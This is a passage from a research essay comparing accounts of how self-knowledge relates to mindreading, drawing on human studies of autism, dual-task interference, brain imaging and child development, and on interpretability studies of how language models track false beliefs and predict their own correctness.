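|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | No advantage | Works | Damage to the common mechanism impairs judgements about self and others |
| Dedicated monitor | Advantage | Fails on the monitor's inputs, but may work on its verdicts | Damage to the monitor impairs only judgements about self |
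| Introspection first | Advantage | Works where the model judges others by its own recall | Loss of the recall signal impairs both, while loss of simulation impairs only judgements about others |
| One mechanism, private evidence | Advantage | Works in the shared component, but not on the recall signal that feeds it | Loss of the recall signal impairs only judgements about self, while damage to the shared component impairs both |

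A comparison with an outsider can separate parity from the other three accounts, but it can't separate those three from one another. A probe that seems to read the recall trace may only be detecting that the composer is obscure, which is public information. If, on the disagreement subset, a probe on one model's activations predicts that model's successes better than an equally good probe on the other model's activations does, the first model's activations hold evidence about that model in particular, whether or not the model uses it.

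Probes are also poor at distinguishing a dedicated monitor from a shared mechanism. Even the output of Nichols and Stich's monitor is in a form that the mindreading system can reason with, so "I don't know" and "Sally doesn't know" could look alike in the late layers despite coming from separate processes. Selective failures are ambiguous as well. If one intervention impairs only the model's judgements about itself and another impairs only those about Sally, the model may have two mechanisms, or the interventions may have cut two inputs to one mechanism. Nichols and Stich say they would have no substantive dispute left if their monitor turned out to be a part of the mindreading system that damage could selectively destroy or spare. They therefore disagree with the mixed view about whether self-detection can survive the loss of everything that mindreading uses.

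Researchers could test Goldman's account by weakening the recall signal while the model estimates what the librarian knows. If the model uses its own success at recall to estimate what others know, its estimate for the librarian should fall along with its estimate for itself. If it uses the signal only to judge its own knowledge, its estimate for the librarian should not change.

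## The view that both rest on machinery not specific to minds

Judging what Sally believes may not require machinery specific to minds, though the accounts compared so far assume it does. To answer the Sally-Anne question, a system has to keep track of two locations for one marble, where Sally left it and where it is now, and report the right one. A stock clerk does much the same when comparing last month's inventory with what is on the shelves today. Perhaps this kind of mindreading and self-monitoring both rely on a general ability to keep different records of the same thing.

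If both abilities rest on machinery that isn't specific to minds, an overlap between them would not show that a language model understands itself by mindreading, as a supporter of self-other parity would conclude. For example, a model might use the same attention heads to judge Sally's knowledge and its own, but if it also needed those heads to answer questions about old photographs, they would not be specific to minds.

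Cohen, Sasaki and German (2015), in *Specialized mechanisms for theory of mind*, distinguish narrow and broad versions of the claim that people have special machinery for such tasks. In the narrow version, the machinery handles only mental states. In the broad version, it handles anything that represents something as being a certain way, including maps and signposts. A mechanism could be more general than either and handle any stored value that may not match its source, such as a variable in a computer program.

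### The false-photograph control

Some psychologists in the 1980s thought that three-year-olds fail false-belief tasks because they assume the mind copies whatever is in front of it, and so cannot conceive of a mind being wrong. Zaitchik-Samet pointed out in her thesis, *On the Preschooler's Problem with the False Belief Task* (1989), that children should then have no trouble with photographs. To test this, she introduced the false-photograph task, in which children watch one puppet photograph an object and another move it, then have to say where the object is in the hidden picture.

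The children found photographs no easier than beliefs. Three- and four-year-olds did no better than chance on the photograph task, and only five-year-olds did well. In a second experiment, four-year-olds answered 94% of the belief questions correctly and 72% of the photograph questions, even though they could say where the object had been when the puppet took the picture and where it was now. Zaitchik-Samet concluded that failure on the false-belief task comes from a wider problem with representations.

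But two tasks can be equally hard for different reasons. In *Misrepresentation and Referential Confusion*, an unpublished manuscript, Perner, Leekam and colleagues report giving 66 children both tasks. The average scores were again similar, but a child's success on one task hardly predicted success on the other (the correlation was 0.15). In a later experiment, having children look at the back of the photograph as they answered raised their success from about 35% to 67%, but having them look at the mistaken character made little difference. The researchers argue that the photograph is only outdated, because it correctly shows where things were when it was taken, whereas a false belief is wrong about the present.

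A signpost matches a false belief more closely than a photograph does. Leekam (2016), in *Social cognitive impairment and autism*, describes a task in which an arrow points to an ice cream van at the playground, the van moves to the church, and the child has to say where the sign shows it to be. The sign now misrepresents the present, as Sally's belief does. Young children's success with signs correlates strongly with their success on false beliefs, even after researchers control for age and performance on photographs. Autistic children do badly with both signs and beliefs, though their success with photographs had seemed to support the narrow version. However, Cohen and colleagues found that adults judge statements about false beliefs faster and more accurately than statements about false written notes. Photographs are still a common control, and the meta-analysis *Common brain areas engaged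 in false belief reasoning and visual perspective taking* lists 15 brain-imaging studies that use them.

### Beliefs, photographs and Python lists in one model

Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) applied this control inside a language model in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*. They worked mainly with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 48 layers of 40 attention heads each, 1,920 in total.

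In one false-belief story, Alice sees a taco truck on Elm Avenue and drives on. Once she is out of sight, Bob moves the truck to Juniper Lane, and the model has to say where Alice would go to find it. In the matching true-belief story, she sees Bob move it before she leaves. The photograph version replaces Alice with a photographer, who takes a picture of the truck either before or after the move, and the model has to say where the truck is in the photograph. Two other sets of stories concern dyed hair and a misplaced library book.

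A third version replaces the story with a short Python program. The program creates a list, a, whose second item is 'R', and defines b from a. It then changes the second item of a to 'S', and the model has to give the second item of b. If the program defined b with "b = a.copy()", b is a separate list and its second item is still 'R'. If it used "b = a", b is only another name for a, so the answer is 'S'. The copy is like Alice's outdated belief, and the alias is like a belief that has been updated.

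To find heads that register whether a belief is out of date, the researchers needed prompts that differed in this respect but had the same right answer. In one prompt, Alice misses the truck's move from Elm Avenue to Juniper Lane, so she would go to Elm Avenue. In the other, she watches the truck move from Juniper Lane to Elm Avenue, so she would again go to Elm Avenue. They ran the model on the second prompt, recorded one head's output at the final token, and substituted it into a run on the first. This would change nothing if the head carried only the answer, but if it carried the information that Alice is up to date, it should push the model towards Juniper Lane, the wrong answer to both prompts.

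Each head's score is the change that patching makes to the gap between two answers:

score = [logit(c) − logit(t)] with the patch − [logit(c) − logit(t)] without it

Here t is the right answer to the prompt that receives the patch, and c is the answer the model should give if the head carries the property in question. A logit is a model's raw score for a possible next token, and widening the gap between two tokens by one logit multiplies the odds between them by about 2.7. The researchers computed these scores for every head, along with scores from two other kinds of pair, one in which the answer changed but the belief's status did not, and one in which both changed.

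Sahin and colleagues found two groups of heads. The ones they call divergence heads responded to whether the belief was out of date and were concentrated in layers 29 to 35. The retrieval heads carried the answer and were concentrated in layers 36 to 46. Across all 1,920 heads, the two sets of scores had a correlation of only 0.21.

The effects of the two groups roughly add up. If x is the list of scores for all the heads in a given kind of pair, then

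x(both change) ≈ x(divergence changes) + x(answer changes)

The correlation between the two sides was 0.98, compared with 0.81 for the divergence scores alone and 0.72 for the answer scores alone. The match depends on individual heads as well as on layers. When the researchers set negative scores to zero, the correlation was 0.97, and it never rose above 0.45 in 5,000 random shuffles of the heads within each layer. In a second model, Gemma-2-27B-it, the correlation was 0.99. In both models, an earlier stage appears to detect whether the representation still matches the world, and a later stage appears to retrieve the answer.

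The earlier stage was much the same for all three kinds of prompt. The divergence scores had a correlation of 0.87 between beliefs and code, 0.85 between photographs and code, and 0.76 between beliefs and photographs. The scores for Alice's beliefs were therefore at least as similar to those for Python lists as to those for photographs.

Similar scores could come from different signals, so the researchers also tried steering. For 22 heads that mattered for outdated beliefs, they derived separate steering directions from beliefs, photographs and code, each time using the contrast between outdated and up-to-date prompts. They scaled each direction to the size of that contrast in the kind of prompt they were steering. On belief prompts, the directions from beliefs moved the model towards the other answer by 20.9 logits more than random directions of the same size. The directions from photographs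 moved it by 23.2 logits, and those from code by 15.6. The table shows each effect as a share of what a task's own directions achieved.

| Prompts steered | Directions from beliefs | Directions from photographs | Directions from code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 100% | 111% | 75% |
| Photographs | 68% | 100% | 23% |
| Code | 36% | 39% | 100% |

The first row is the strongest evidence that the signal is general. Directions from photographs worked better on beliefs than the beliefs task's own directions, even though the researchers derived and tested each task's own directions on the same prompts, which should have given those directions an advantage. The effects almost disappeared when the researchers gave each head another head's direction. But if the three tasks used exactly the same signal, every cell would be near 100%, whereas code directions had less than a quarter of the full effect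 on photographs. The tasks seem to share part of a signal, and each also seems to use something specific to that task.

### What the divergence heads may be tracking

In all the stories, the outdated answer is the first place or colour mentioned, so a head that simply pointed to the first one would look like a divergence head. Programs allow a better test, because one can move the relevant items without changing whether b is a copy. Sahin and colleagues compared the divergence heads' outputs on 144 programs and found that the outputs grouped mainly by whether b was a copy or an alias (a rank correlation of 0.85) and only weakly by position (0.21 at most). Patching these heads also had nearly its full effect when the copy and alias programs had their answers at the same position.

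Another test used programs with one copy and one alias of the same list, and asked about either an item that had changed or one that had not. The heads' outputs reflected whether the question was about the copy, but showed no clear sign of whether the item differed from the original. This result fits the idea that the heads signal which version to use, the stored one or the live one, at least as well as the idea that they signal a disagreement between the two.

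The evidence that this signal determines the answer is weaker. The researchers took the average difference in activations between false-belief and true-belief prompts, multiplied it by four, and added it to the model's activations just before the last few layers. On true-belief stories, the retrieval heads then attended more to the old location than to the current one, and accuracy fell from 93% to 64%, compared with 86% for a random direction. Subtracting the difference on false-belief stories also redirected attention, but accuracy fell only from 97% to 94%, compared with 95% for a random direction. The retrieval heads' attention therefore explains only some of the model's choice.

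Sahin and colleagues found heads that are not selective for beliefs, but they note that other parts of the model might be. They tested two models on simple, regularly structured stories, and models that pass such stories often fail on more varied ones. They also examined only the final token, after the model has read everything. By then the model must already have worked out, depending on the story, that Alice could not see the truck move, that the photographer had already taken the picture, or that the program made a copy. These inferences use different evidence, and one of them could rely on machinery specific to minds even if all three feed the same signal.

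Perner and colleagues' objection to photographs also applies to the copied lists used as controls, because a copy accurately records what the original used to contain. A misleading signpost would test whether the model has machinery for representations that are wrong about the present. Without that test, the results show only that the model treats an outdated belief much like other outdated records, a similarity that photographs could already capture.

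### Looking up what Bob believes

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced more of the process, including how a model takes account of what a character can see. In one of their stories, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. Both containers are opaque. The model has to say what Bob believes the bottle contains, or answer "unknown" if he has no belief about it. In Llama-3-70B-Instruct, the process runs roughly as follows:

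1. The model labels each item by its order of appearance. Bob is the first character and Carla the second, the bottle is the first object and the cup the second, and beer is the first drink and coffee the second.
2. At the word "beer", it stores copies of the labels for Bob and the bottle alongside the label for beer. At "coffee", it does the same for Carla, the cup and coffee.
3. When the question mentions Bob and the bottle, copies of their labels pass to the final token. Attention heads there find the earlier token with matching labels and bring back the label "first drink".
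4. Later heads match "first drink" to the drinks in the story and bring back the word "beer".

Prakash and colleagues call each of these searches a lookback. The model puts one copy of a label, the address, next to information it may use later, and another copy, the pointer, where it will use that information. Attention then connects the two copies and carries the information forward. Because the question comes after the text, this saves the model from working out every possible answer in advance.

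In the most telling experiment, researchers copied the final token's activations from one story into another. In the receiving story, the first drink is beer and the second is coffee, and the question is about Carla's cup, which holds coffee. In the source story, Carla comes first and fills her cup with tea, so the answer is tea, the first drink. Copying the activations after layer 56 made the model answer "tea". Copying them between layers 34 and 52 made it answer "beer", which is wrong in both stories. At that stage the activations evidently carried the label "first drink", which the model matched to beer in the receiving story.

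Nothing in these two lookbacks has to do with belief. The same labels could record who owns which coat, and earlier researchers had found that models use them to track entities in general. A third lookback comes closer to mindreading. If the story says that Bob can observe Carla's actions, the model should say that Bob believes the cup contains coffee. Otherwise it should say "unknown". Prakash and colleagues found that the model attaches a label to the sentence about who can see whom. At later tokens, the model uses this label to retrieve information about the character being watched, probably that character's order label, though the experiments don't establish this.

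It is unclear whether even this step is specific to minds. It might be a rule that adds whatever Carla does to Bob's record. One way to test this would be to replace Bob and Carla with two computer folders, one of which automatically receives every change made to the other. If the same components handled the folders, the model would be tracking which records update together, whether or not sight is involved.

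Sahin and colleagues suggest that their findings might fit with these if the divergence signal selects the stored or the current version and a lookback then fetches it. This should be testable in a single model, because Prakash and colleagues also studied Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct.

### A model's own outdated information

A language model's knowledge can go out of date after its training data ends. When researchers asked Llama-2-7B-Chat, whose training data ends in 2022, who coaches the football club Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, it named Thomas Tuchel instead of Luis Enrique. Its stored answer had once been correct, like Sally's belief about the marble. If divergence detection is general, the heads that handle Alice's belief about the truck might also handle the model's stored answer about the coach. Self-knowledge and knowledge of others would then share machinery without depending on a faculty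 for minds.

Nobody appears to have tested this. Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) ran the nearest experiment, the source of the football question, in *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*. They collected 1,342 facts that change over time, such as who leads a government or coaches a team, and marked whether each answer had changed since a model's cutoff date. A probe on the model's activations separated changed facts from unchanged ones with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.93 across six models. Existing methods based on confidence, consistency or correctness scored between 0.49 and 0.56, close to chance.

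The probe presumably reads something like an estimate of how likely a fact is to have changed, since the model has no information about what happened after its training and so can't compare its stored answer with the current one. For example, a football coach who had already been in the job for years is fairly likely to have been replaced. The estimate reflects more than how readily facts of that kind change. When only a fifth of the answers could be checked, the probe caught 63% of the outdated facts, while a baseline built on how readily such facts change caught 49%. But an outsider who had read the same training text could make a similar estimate, so this isn't evidence of privileged access.

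Alice's story differs because the text reports the move. To test self-knowledge in a matching way, researchers could tell the model that Luis Enrique now coaches the club, then ask whom it would have named before reading this. Gopnik's sweet-box question similarly asks children what they thought was in the box before they looked. Researchers could then patch the divergence heads from a story in which Alice is up to date into this prompt. If the model switched from Tuchel to Luis Enrique, the heads would be working on its own stored knowledge as well as on characters' beliefs. Asking the same question about another assistant with the same cutoff would show whether it matters that the outdated knowledge is the model's own.

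Even a positive result would cover only part of metacognition. When a model can't recall when a minor composer was born, the problem isn't an outdated record. The model may have no record at all, or several weak ones, and a mechanism that chooses between old and current versions wouldn't help. Elbadry and colleagues' results also suggest that the two problems are separate. The direction their probe used was almost perpendicular to the directions for correctness and uncertainty, and removing those two directions from the activations changed the probe's AUROC by at most 0.002. To explain confidence as well, the general-machinery view would need another general process, perhaps one that tracks how clearly one candidate answer stands out from the others, and its supporters would have to show that judgements about other people use that process too.

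## What studies of people show

If people judge their own thoughts with the machinery they use to judge other people's, whatever impairs one ability should impair the other. Psychologists have looked for this in autistic people, many of whom find mindreading difficult, and in people who are using their mindreading for another task at the same time. *Linking Metacognition and Mindreading* (Nicholson, Williams and colleagues, 2020) reports tests of both kinds. Carruthers, whose theory the study tested, was one of the researchers.

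### Making mindreading harder

The first experiment compared 25 autistic children and teenagers with 25 others of similar age and IQ. On each trial, a child saw two patches and had three seconds to click on the one with more pixels or, in another version, the one that was a lighter blue. In the explicit task, the computer then asked "Are you confident?" In the implicit task, it showed a triangle and a circle instead. Answering "yes" or clicking the triangle won 30 points if the child had picked the right patch and lost 30 if not. Answering "no" or clicking the circle won 10 points for a right pick and lost 10 for a wrong one. The two tasks had the same payoffs, but only the explicit task mentioned the child's state of mind. The implicit task resembles the gambling tasks that researchers give to monkeys.

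Children who are better at telling the patches apart may look better at judging themselves, so the researchers used a measure that corrects for this. They scored performance as d′, a standard measure of how well someone tells two things apart, which is zero at chance. A second score, meta-d′, measures how well confidence separates right choices from wrong ones. It is the d′ that would produce the observed match if confidence used all the information behind the choices. The final measure is

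M-ratio = meta-d′ / d′

An M-ratio of 1 means confidence reflects all the information that went into the choice. A lower value means some of that information was lost, and a higher value means confidence also drew on other information, as when someone notices a slip after clicking.

The two groups picked the right patch equally well. On the explicit task, the autistic group's M-ratio averaged 0.51 and the other group's 1.45, a difference of 0.67 standard deviations. On the implicit task, the groups did not differ reliably, and the autistic group's average was higher. Scores on the two tasks were unrelated. In *Relationships between implicit and explicit uncertainty monitoring and mindreading* (2019), Nicholson, Williams and colleagues had also found a group difference on the explicit task but not the implicit one, in adults, using an implicit task that let people skip hard trials.

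Nicholson and colleagues think the implicit task measures a response to risk, as Carruthers had argued about the monkeys. On their account, an easy choice feels good, and that feeling makes a large stake attractive without the child having to think about being certain. The payoffs fit this reading. If p is the chance of having picked the right patch, the triangle is worth 60p − 30 points on average and the circle 20p − 10. Even a guess between two patches is right half the time, so the triangle is never the worse bet. Children who switched to the circle on hard trials were giving up points on average to avoid a large loss. The same is true of children who answered "no" in the explicit task, so those answers may be partly bets too.

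Autism could damage both abilities even if they use separate mechanisms. The second experiment therefore tested 160 adults without autism, each of whom did one of the two tasks. Half of them did it while listening to short phrases, such as "That's not what I was told", and choosing which of two words described the speaker ("uneasy" was right, "provoked" wrong). If judging one's own confidence needs a resource that mindreading also needs, this second task should make people judge their confidence less well. It did, by 0.47 standard deviations, although they picked patches about as well as people without the second task. Performance on the implicit task did not drop reliably.

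Any second task might have had this effect, so 62 new participants did the explicit task while judging whether the speaker was male or female. Half heard the original phrases, and the rest heard actors read sentences in a neutral voice with the words in reverse order. Neither version reliably lowered the M-ratio.

| Second task during the explicit task | d′ | meta-d′ | Average M-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
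| None | 1.31 | 1.76 | 1.52 |
| Speaker's feelings | 1.27 | 1.13 | 0.02 |
| Speaker's sex, original phrases | 1.23 | 1.14 | 1.02 |
| Speaker's sex, reversed sentences | 1.16 | 1.43 | 1.73 |

The table makes the result look less clear-cut. The average M-ratio of 0.02, which suggests that the listeners' confidence was almost unrelated to their accuracy, may be misleading because individual ratios become extreme when someone's d′ is small, and the standard deviation was 3.98. Dividing the average meta-d′ by the average d′ gives 0.89 for these listeners, who judged the speaker's feelings. That is well below the 1.34 for people with no second task, but only slightly below the 0.93 for people who judged the speaker's sex from the original phrases.

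Nicholson and colleagues added the reversed sentences because they foresaw that people might pick up a speaker's feelings automatically. If people did, the results still favour a shared resource, but only the reversed sentences are a clean control. Those sentences were probably also the easiest to deal with, since they had little meaning to follow and the two possible answers never changed. *The future of metacognition research* (2024) describes the control task as similarly demanding, but Nicholson and colleagues concede that choosing between new emotion words each time may take more attention or working memory.

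A defender of a dedicated monitor could also reply that the interference comes from applying words for mental states. The confidence question requires people to apply the word "confident", and the task about feelings requires words like "uneasy". A separate monitor could detect the uncertainty, and the interference could come later, when people put it into words. This would explain why the implicit task didn't suffer, since the triangle and circle involve no such words. Nichols and Stich's theory can allow the two mechanisms to share concepts.

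The interference doesn't count against Goldman's account either. If people understand others by introspecting on what they would feel themselves, a mindreading task will use introspection and so interfere with another task that needs it. Nicholson and colleagues accept this, and rely on the autism results to argue against Goldman.

### How consistent the autism results are

*A meta-analysis and critical review of metacognitive accuracy in autism* (Carpenter and Williams, 2022) pooled 17 studies with 412 autistic and 453 non-autistic participants. The autistic participants judged their own performance less accurately, by 0.47 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.75). The gap was 0.59 among children and 0.27 among adults, and the interval for adults included zero. Autistic participants were less accurate when rating their confidence in an answer (by 0.45), but on average they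 predicted what they would later remember as accurately as non-autistic participants did. The estimate for these predictions is very imprecise, with an interval from −0.84 to 0.85.

Autistic adults may have found other ways to do the tasks. Carpenter, Williams and Nicholson (2019), in *Putting Your Money Where Your Mouth is*, had 21 autistic and 20 comparison adults bet up to five counters on each of their answers. The two groups' bets tracked their accuracy about equally well, but the autistic adults took longer to place them, 2.09 seconds on average against 1.83. In the comparison group, but not the autistic group, people who were better at reading the minds of characters in a film also bet faster. Carpenter and colleagues therefore suggest that the autistic adults reasoned their way to bets that the others made intuitively. However, the accuracy of people's bets was unrelated to their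 mindreading in either group, which a shared mechanism doesn't predict.

The pooled results give no sign that autism impairs metacognition more than mindreading, a possibility that Williams, Lind and Happé had used to argue for a private channel. Nicholson and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that puts the mindreading gap at 0.88 standard deviations, nearly twice the metacognition gap that Carpenter and Williams found. Comparisons between different tests are rough, since a noisy test makes any gap look smaller.

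Newer studies haven't settled the matter. *Dissociation between implicit and explicit gaze perception and their metacognitive representations* (2026) finds the same split between explicit and implicit tasks in about 60 people. Those with more autistic traits gave less accurate confidence ratings on an explicit gaze task (a correlation of −0.34), but not on an implicit one (0.01). But even the half with fewer autistic traits had an AUROC of only 0.54 on the explicit task, where chance is 0.5, so they showed little self-knowledge either.

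*Reduced Susceptibility to the Dunning–Kruger Effect in Autistic Employees* (2025) compared people's scores on a reasoning test with their own estimates of those scores. Among low scorers, autistic employees overestimated themselves less than others did, and among high scorers they underestimated themselves more. Both results could come from a general tendency to rate oneself lower, which is different from being worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

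If people use the same mechanism to judge their own knowledge and other people's, those who are good at one should also tend to be good at the other. Nicholson and colleagues report correlations of about 0.25 between explicit confidence and mindreading in several studies, though not on every mindreading test. *Link between metacognition and social cognition in schizophrenia* (2023), a meta-analysis, also finds a small-to-medium correlation between metacognition and theory of mind. However, some of its studies measured metacognition with an interview scale that also rates how well people understand others, so part of the correlation comes from overlap between the measures. Correlations of this size are consistent with a shared mechanism, but general ability or motivation could also produce them.

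### Where the brain responds

Brain scans can show whether judgements about oneself and about others engage the same regions. In *Thinking about thinking*, Vaccaro and Fleming (2018) pooled 47 imaging studies of metacognition with 2,215 participants. They mapped where the studies' peaks of activity clustered more than expected by chance, and compared this map with one of activity linked to "mentalising", another word for mindreading. Both maps included midline regions in the medial prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, and in the precuneus, further back.

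In much of this network, the two sets of activity lay near each other, but they clearly overlapped only in two parts of the medial prefrontal cortex. Vaccaro and Fleming suggest that these areas may represent thoughts about thoughts, whether those thoughts are one's own or someone else's. Other regions appeared in only one map. For example, the insula appeared only for metacognition, and the temporoparietal junction, above and behind the ear, only for mindreading.

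Mindreading studies usually have people read stories about characters' beliefs, whereas metacognition studies ask people how sure they are about a picture or a memory. The two maps of brain activity might differ because stories differ from pictures. Vaccaro and Fleming therefore called for experiments that give the same people matched mindreading and metacognition tasks.

Jiang, Wang and Wan (2022), in *Metacognition and mentalizing are associated with distinct neural representations of decision uncertainty*, ran such an experiment with 28 adults. In one task, participants saw a cloud of dots, some moving together and the rest at random. They judged which way the cloud was moving and rated how unsure they were. In another task, they watched someone else's trials and estimated how unsure that person was. Here the random dots stood still, so observers could easily see how hard each trial was.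 A bar showed them how long the person took to answer, but they didn't see the answer. Participants also did the second task with their own earlier trials, as if their past selves were other people.

The ratings separated right from wrong answers about equally well in every task, with an average AUROC between 0.67 and 0.71. After the researchers removed from the ratings everything that difficulty and response time could explain, people's ratings of their current uncertainty still predicted their mistakes, but their estimates about someone else and about their own past trials did not.

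Only the person doing the task saw the random dots move, so what looks like privileged access to one's current decision may instead reflect a difference in what people saw. Some clouds are more misleading than others of the same official difficulty, and people may have rated themselves less sure after seeing a misleading one. Jiang and colleagues kept the dots still for observers so that the observers' own uncertainty wouldn't affect their estimates. A stricter test of private evidence would also need observers who see the same moving cloud and the other person's answer.

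The scans also showed different brain activity for the two tasks. The leftover part of people's ratings of themselves correlated with activity in the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, a midline region involved in monitoring one's own performance. The leftover part of their estimates of another person's uncertainty correlated with activity in the temporoparietal junction and in a part of the medial prefrontal cortex near the cingulate region. Jiang and colleagues conclude that metacognition and mindreading are independent processes.

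They also found that the cingulate region was more active when people were unsure of their own estimates about others. People apparently monitor their thinking about other minds as they monitor their other thinking. This complicates any argument from overlapping brain activity, because a region could be active in both kinds of task only because people are judging how well they are doing.

Li, Dai and Jia (2022), in *The difference between metacognition and mindreading*, reached a similar conclusion by shining near-infrared light through the scalp to measure blood oxygen. Thirty-four students learned 30 word pairs, then predicted how likely they were to recall each one and how likely a person of their choice was to recall it. Predictions about the other person produced more activity in the right temporoparietal junction, among other areas, and predictions about themselves produced more in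 the right fusiform gyrus, which the researchers link to memory retrieval. But this method can't reach the medial prefrontal cortex, where Vaccaro and Fleming found the overlap. The students also remembered studying the pairs themselves and had no comparable information about the other person, so the difference in activity may come from the evidence they used.

Carruthers's theory allows for that kind of difference. The inputs differ between the two cases, so the regions that handle them should respond differently even if a single system interprets them all. Jiang and colleagues could also have missed a shared region. They searched for activity that rises and falls with a rating, so they wouldn't have detected a region that was equally active on every trial.

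Overlap is also hard to interpret. Each point in Jiang and colleagues' scans was a cube three millimetres across, which contains hundreds of thousands of neurons, so separate groups for oneself and for others could sit side by side in it. Disrupting a region would give more direct evidence. If magnetic stimulation of the temporoparietal junction made people worse at judging both a stranger's confidence and their own, but no worse at the dot task, it would be hard to maintain that self-monitoring is independent of mindreading.

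### When children know that they don't know

If people use the same machinery to model their own minds and other people's, children should come to understand both at about the same age. Wellman and colleagues' 2001 meta-analysis fits this prediction for false beliefs, but the questions about the self concerned beliefs the children had already given up.

Asking children about their present ignorance avoids that problem. Rohwer, Kloo and Perner (2012), in *Escape from Metaignorance*, tested 92 children aged three to seven. Some saw which toy went into a box, and others had no idea what the toy could be. In these two cases, even three-year-olds could say whether they knew what was in the box. In the "partial exposure" version, children saw two toys and knew that one of them was in the box but not which one. Younger children tended to say that they knew, and only those older than five reliably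 judged their own knowledge correctly.

Perhaps the younger children answered by checking whether a toy came to mind. That would give the right answer when they had seen the toy go in or had no idea what it was, and the wrong answer when they knew it was one of two toys. If so, they were using some private evidence, but badly. The result also fits poorly with the view that self-knowledge comes first, because many children understand other people's false beliefs at age four.

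Newer experiments suggest that the test setting hid some of what three-year-olds know. In Kim and colleagues (2016), *Young Children's Sensitivity to Their Own Ignorance in Informing Others*, children overstated their knowledge when an experimenter asked them directly. When they could inform someone else, they conveyed their ignorance better, by declining to answer or gesturing that they were unsure.

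Meyer, Proft and colleagues (2026), in *Three‐year‐old Children Make Explicit Metacognitive Judgments*, then gave the direct question a practical purpose. In four preregistered studies with 195 children, an experimenter hid one of three toy animals, and a partner who needed to name it asked the child, "Do you know which animal it is?" Three-year-olds said they didn't know on 81% of trials when they had only a blurry view of the animal, and on 63% when they couldn't see it at all. They almost never said this when they saw it clearly, so they weren't just saying "no" to everything.

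According to Meyer and colleagues, three-year-olds in Rohwer and colleagues' task had admitted ignorance only 22% of the time. Having a partner may not have made the difference, though. When the experimenter who had hidden the animal asked the question herself, three-year-olds still said they didn't know on 45% of trials, which was not statistically different from the rate in the matching version with a partner. Other changes may have helped, such as having children choose among three animals instead of two, which makes a guess less likely to be right. In the one study that put this question to both age groups, five-year-olds admitted ignorance 61% of the time, less often than three-year-olds. That is hard to explain if the task measures only a growing ability to notice what one doesn't know.

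Success at three weakens the case against self-knowledge coming first, but it doesn't show that children are introspecting. The task concerns scene knowledge, and a child can work out that she doesn't know which animal is in the box because she didn't see it go in. She could reason the same way about another child. Kloo and colleagues (2020) similarly suggest in *Knowing minds* that mindreading and metacognition may develop together because both require understanding that people need access to information to know things.

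Judging what is in one's own memory leaves less room for that inference. *Kids as young as two can judge the reliability of their own word knowledge* (Young, 2022) reports an eye-tracking study suggesting that two-year-olds are sensitive to how well they know a word, long before they can say so. Like the monkeys, the children may be responding to a signal about memory without any thought about having a mind.

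Noticing a gap in one's knowledge is also different from suspecting that one is wrong. Helming, O'Madagain and Tomasello (2024) point out that the toddlers in the studies they discuss recognised that they lacked information, but showed no sign of having formed a belief and then doubted it. Doubting one's current belief is the closest counterpart to understanding that Sally is mistaken, and it would be a better test of whether the two abilities develop together.

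### Which account fits best

Together, the studies of people give moderate support to the idea that one mechanism helps to produce explicit judgements about both oneself and others. Nichols and Stich, like Goldman, predicted that autistic people would monitor their own minds normally, but the pooled results for children go against this. Both accounts can be adjusted. Nichols and Stich could say that a dedicated monitor supplies the signal people use in the implicit tasks, and that shared machinery puts it into words. Goldman could say that autism damages introspection itself, and so mindreading too. Nicholson and colleagues concede that their experiments can't rule this out.

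It is harder to choose between parity and a shared mechanism with private evidence. People probably do have some evidence about their current decisions that observers lack, at least a sense of how easily an answer came. Carruthers can accept that, because he counts feelings and inner speech among the things people interpret. The two views disagree instead about whether anyone can detect a belief or a decision without such cues. Experiments on confidence about patches, dots and word pairs don't test this.

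These studies also don't show that the shared resource is specific to minds. The control task, judging whether a speaker is male or female, doesn't require people to think about any representation, mental or otherwise. A better control would have them keep track of where an outdated photograph or a misleading signpost shows an object to be while they rate their confidence. If that interfered as much as judging a speaker's feelings does, the general-machinery view would explain the results at least as well as a faculty for mindreading.

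## Whether a model can predict its own correctness better than another model can

If a language model has privileged access to its stored knowledge and uses it, it should predict which questions it will get right better than another equally able model can. For a fair comparison, the other model needs to know the first model's record. A model may do badly on Roman history without any internal sign of difficulty, and anyone who had seen its past answers could predict that.

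Two equally capable models are hard to find, and a more capable model may be better at predicting whether any model's answers are correct, including its own. A fair comparison therefore has each of two models predict both its own correctness and the other's. General ability should help a model with both predictions, so if models have privileged access to their own knowledge, the two self-predictions should be more accurate on average than the two cross-predictions. Kadavath and colleagues (2022) found a small gap of this kind, 0.013 in AUROC, and a similar one when they looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong.

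### Llama and Qwen predict each other

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) ran this comparison with larger models, Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, in *Generalized Correctness Models*. Both models answered questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering dozens of academic subjects, and another model graded their answers using the answer key. The researchers then trained each model to predict its own grades and, separately, the other model's. They used about 10,000 questions for training and about 3,500 for testing. In one version the predictor saw only the question, as with P(IK), and in the other it also saw the answer, as with P(True).

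| Predictor | Model it predicts | Accuracy, question only | AUROC, question only | AUROC, question and answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Llama | 77.6% | 0.747 | 0.788 |
| Qwen | Llama | 78.2% | 0.753 | 0.875 |
| Qwen | Qwen | 83.1% | 0.763 | 0.838 |
| Llama | Qwen | 82.8% | 0.732 | 0.784 |

Given only the question, Llama was 77.6% accurate at predicting whether its own answer would be correct, and Qwen was 78.2% accurate at predicting whether Llama's would be. Xiao and colleagues conclude that models have little or no privileged information about their own correctness. But Llama answered 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly, so always predicting a correct answer would have been about as accurate as either model.

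Such a predictor gets no credit under AUROC. On this measure the two models were almost equally good at predicting Llama, but Qwen was somewhat better than Llama at predicting Qwen. Self-predictions averaged 0.755 and cross-predictions 0.743. Two pairs of smaller models showed the same pattern, with gaps of 0.009 and 0.005. Differences this small could easily be due to chance, though self-prediction scored higher in all three pairs, as it did in 2022.

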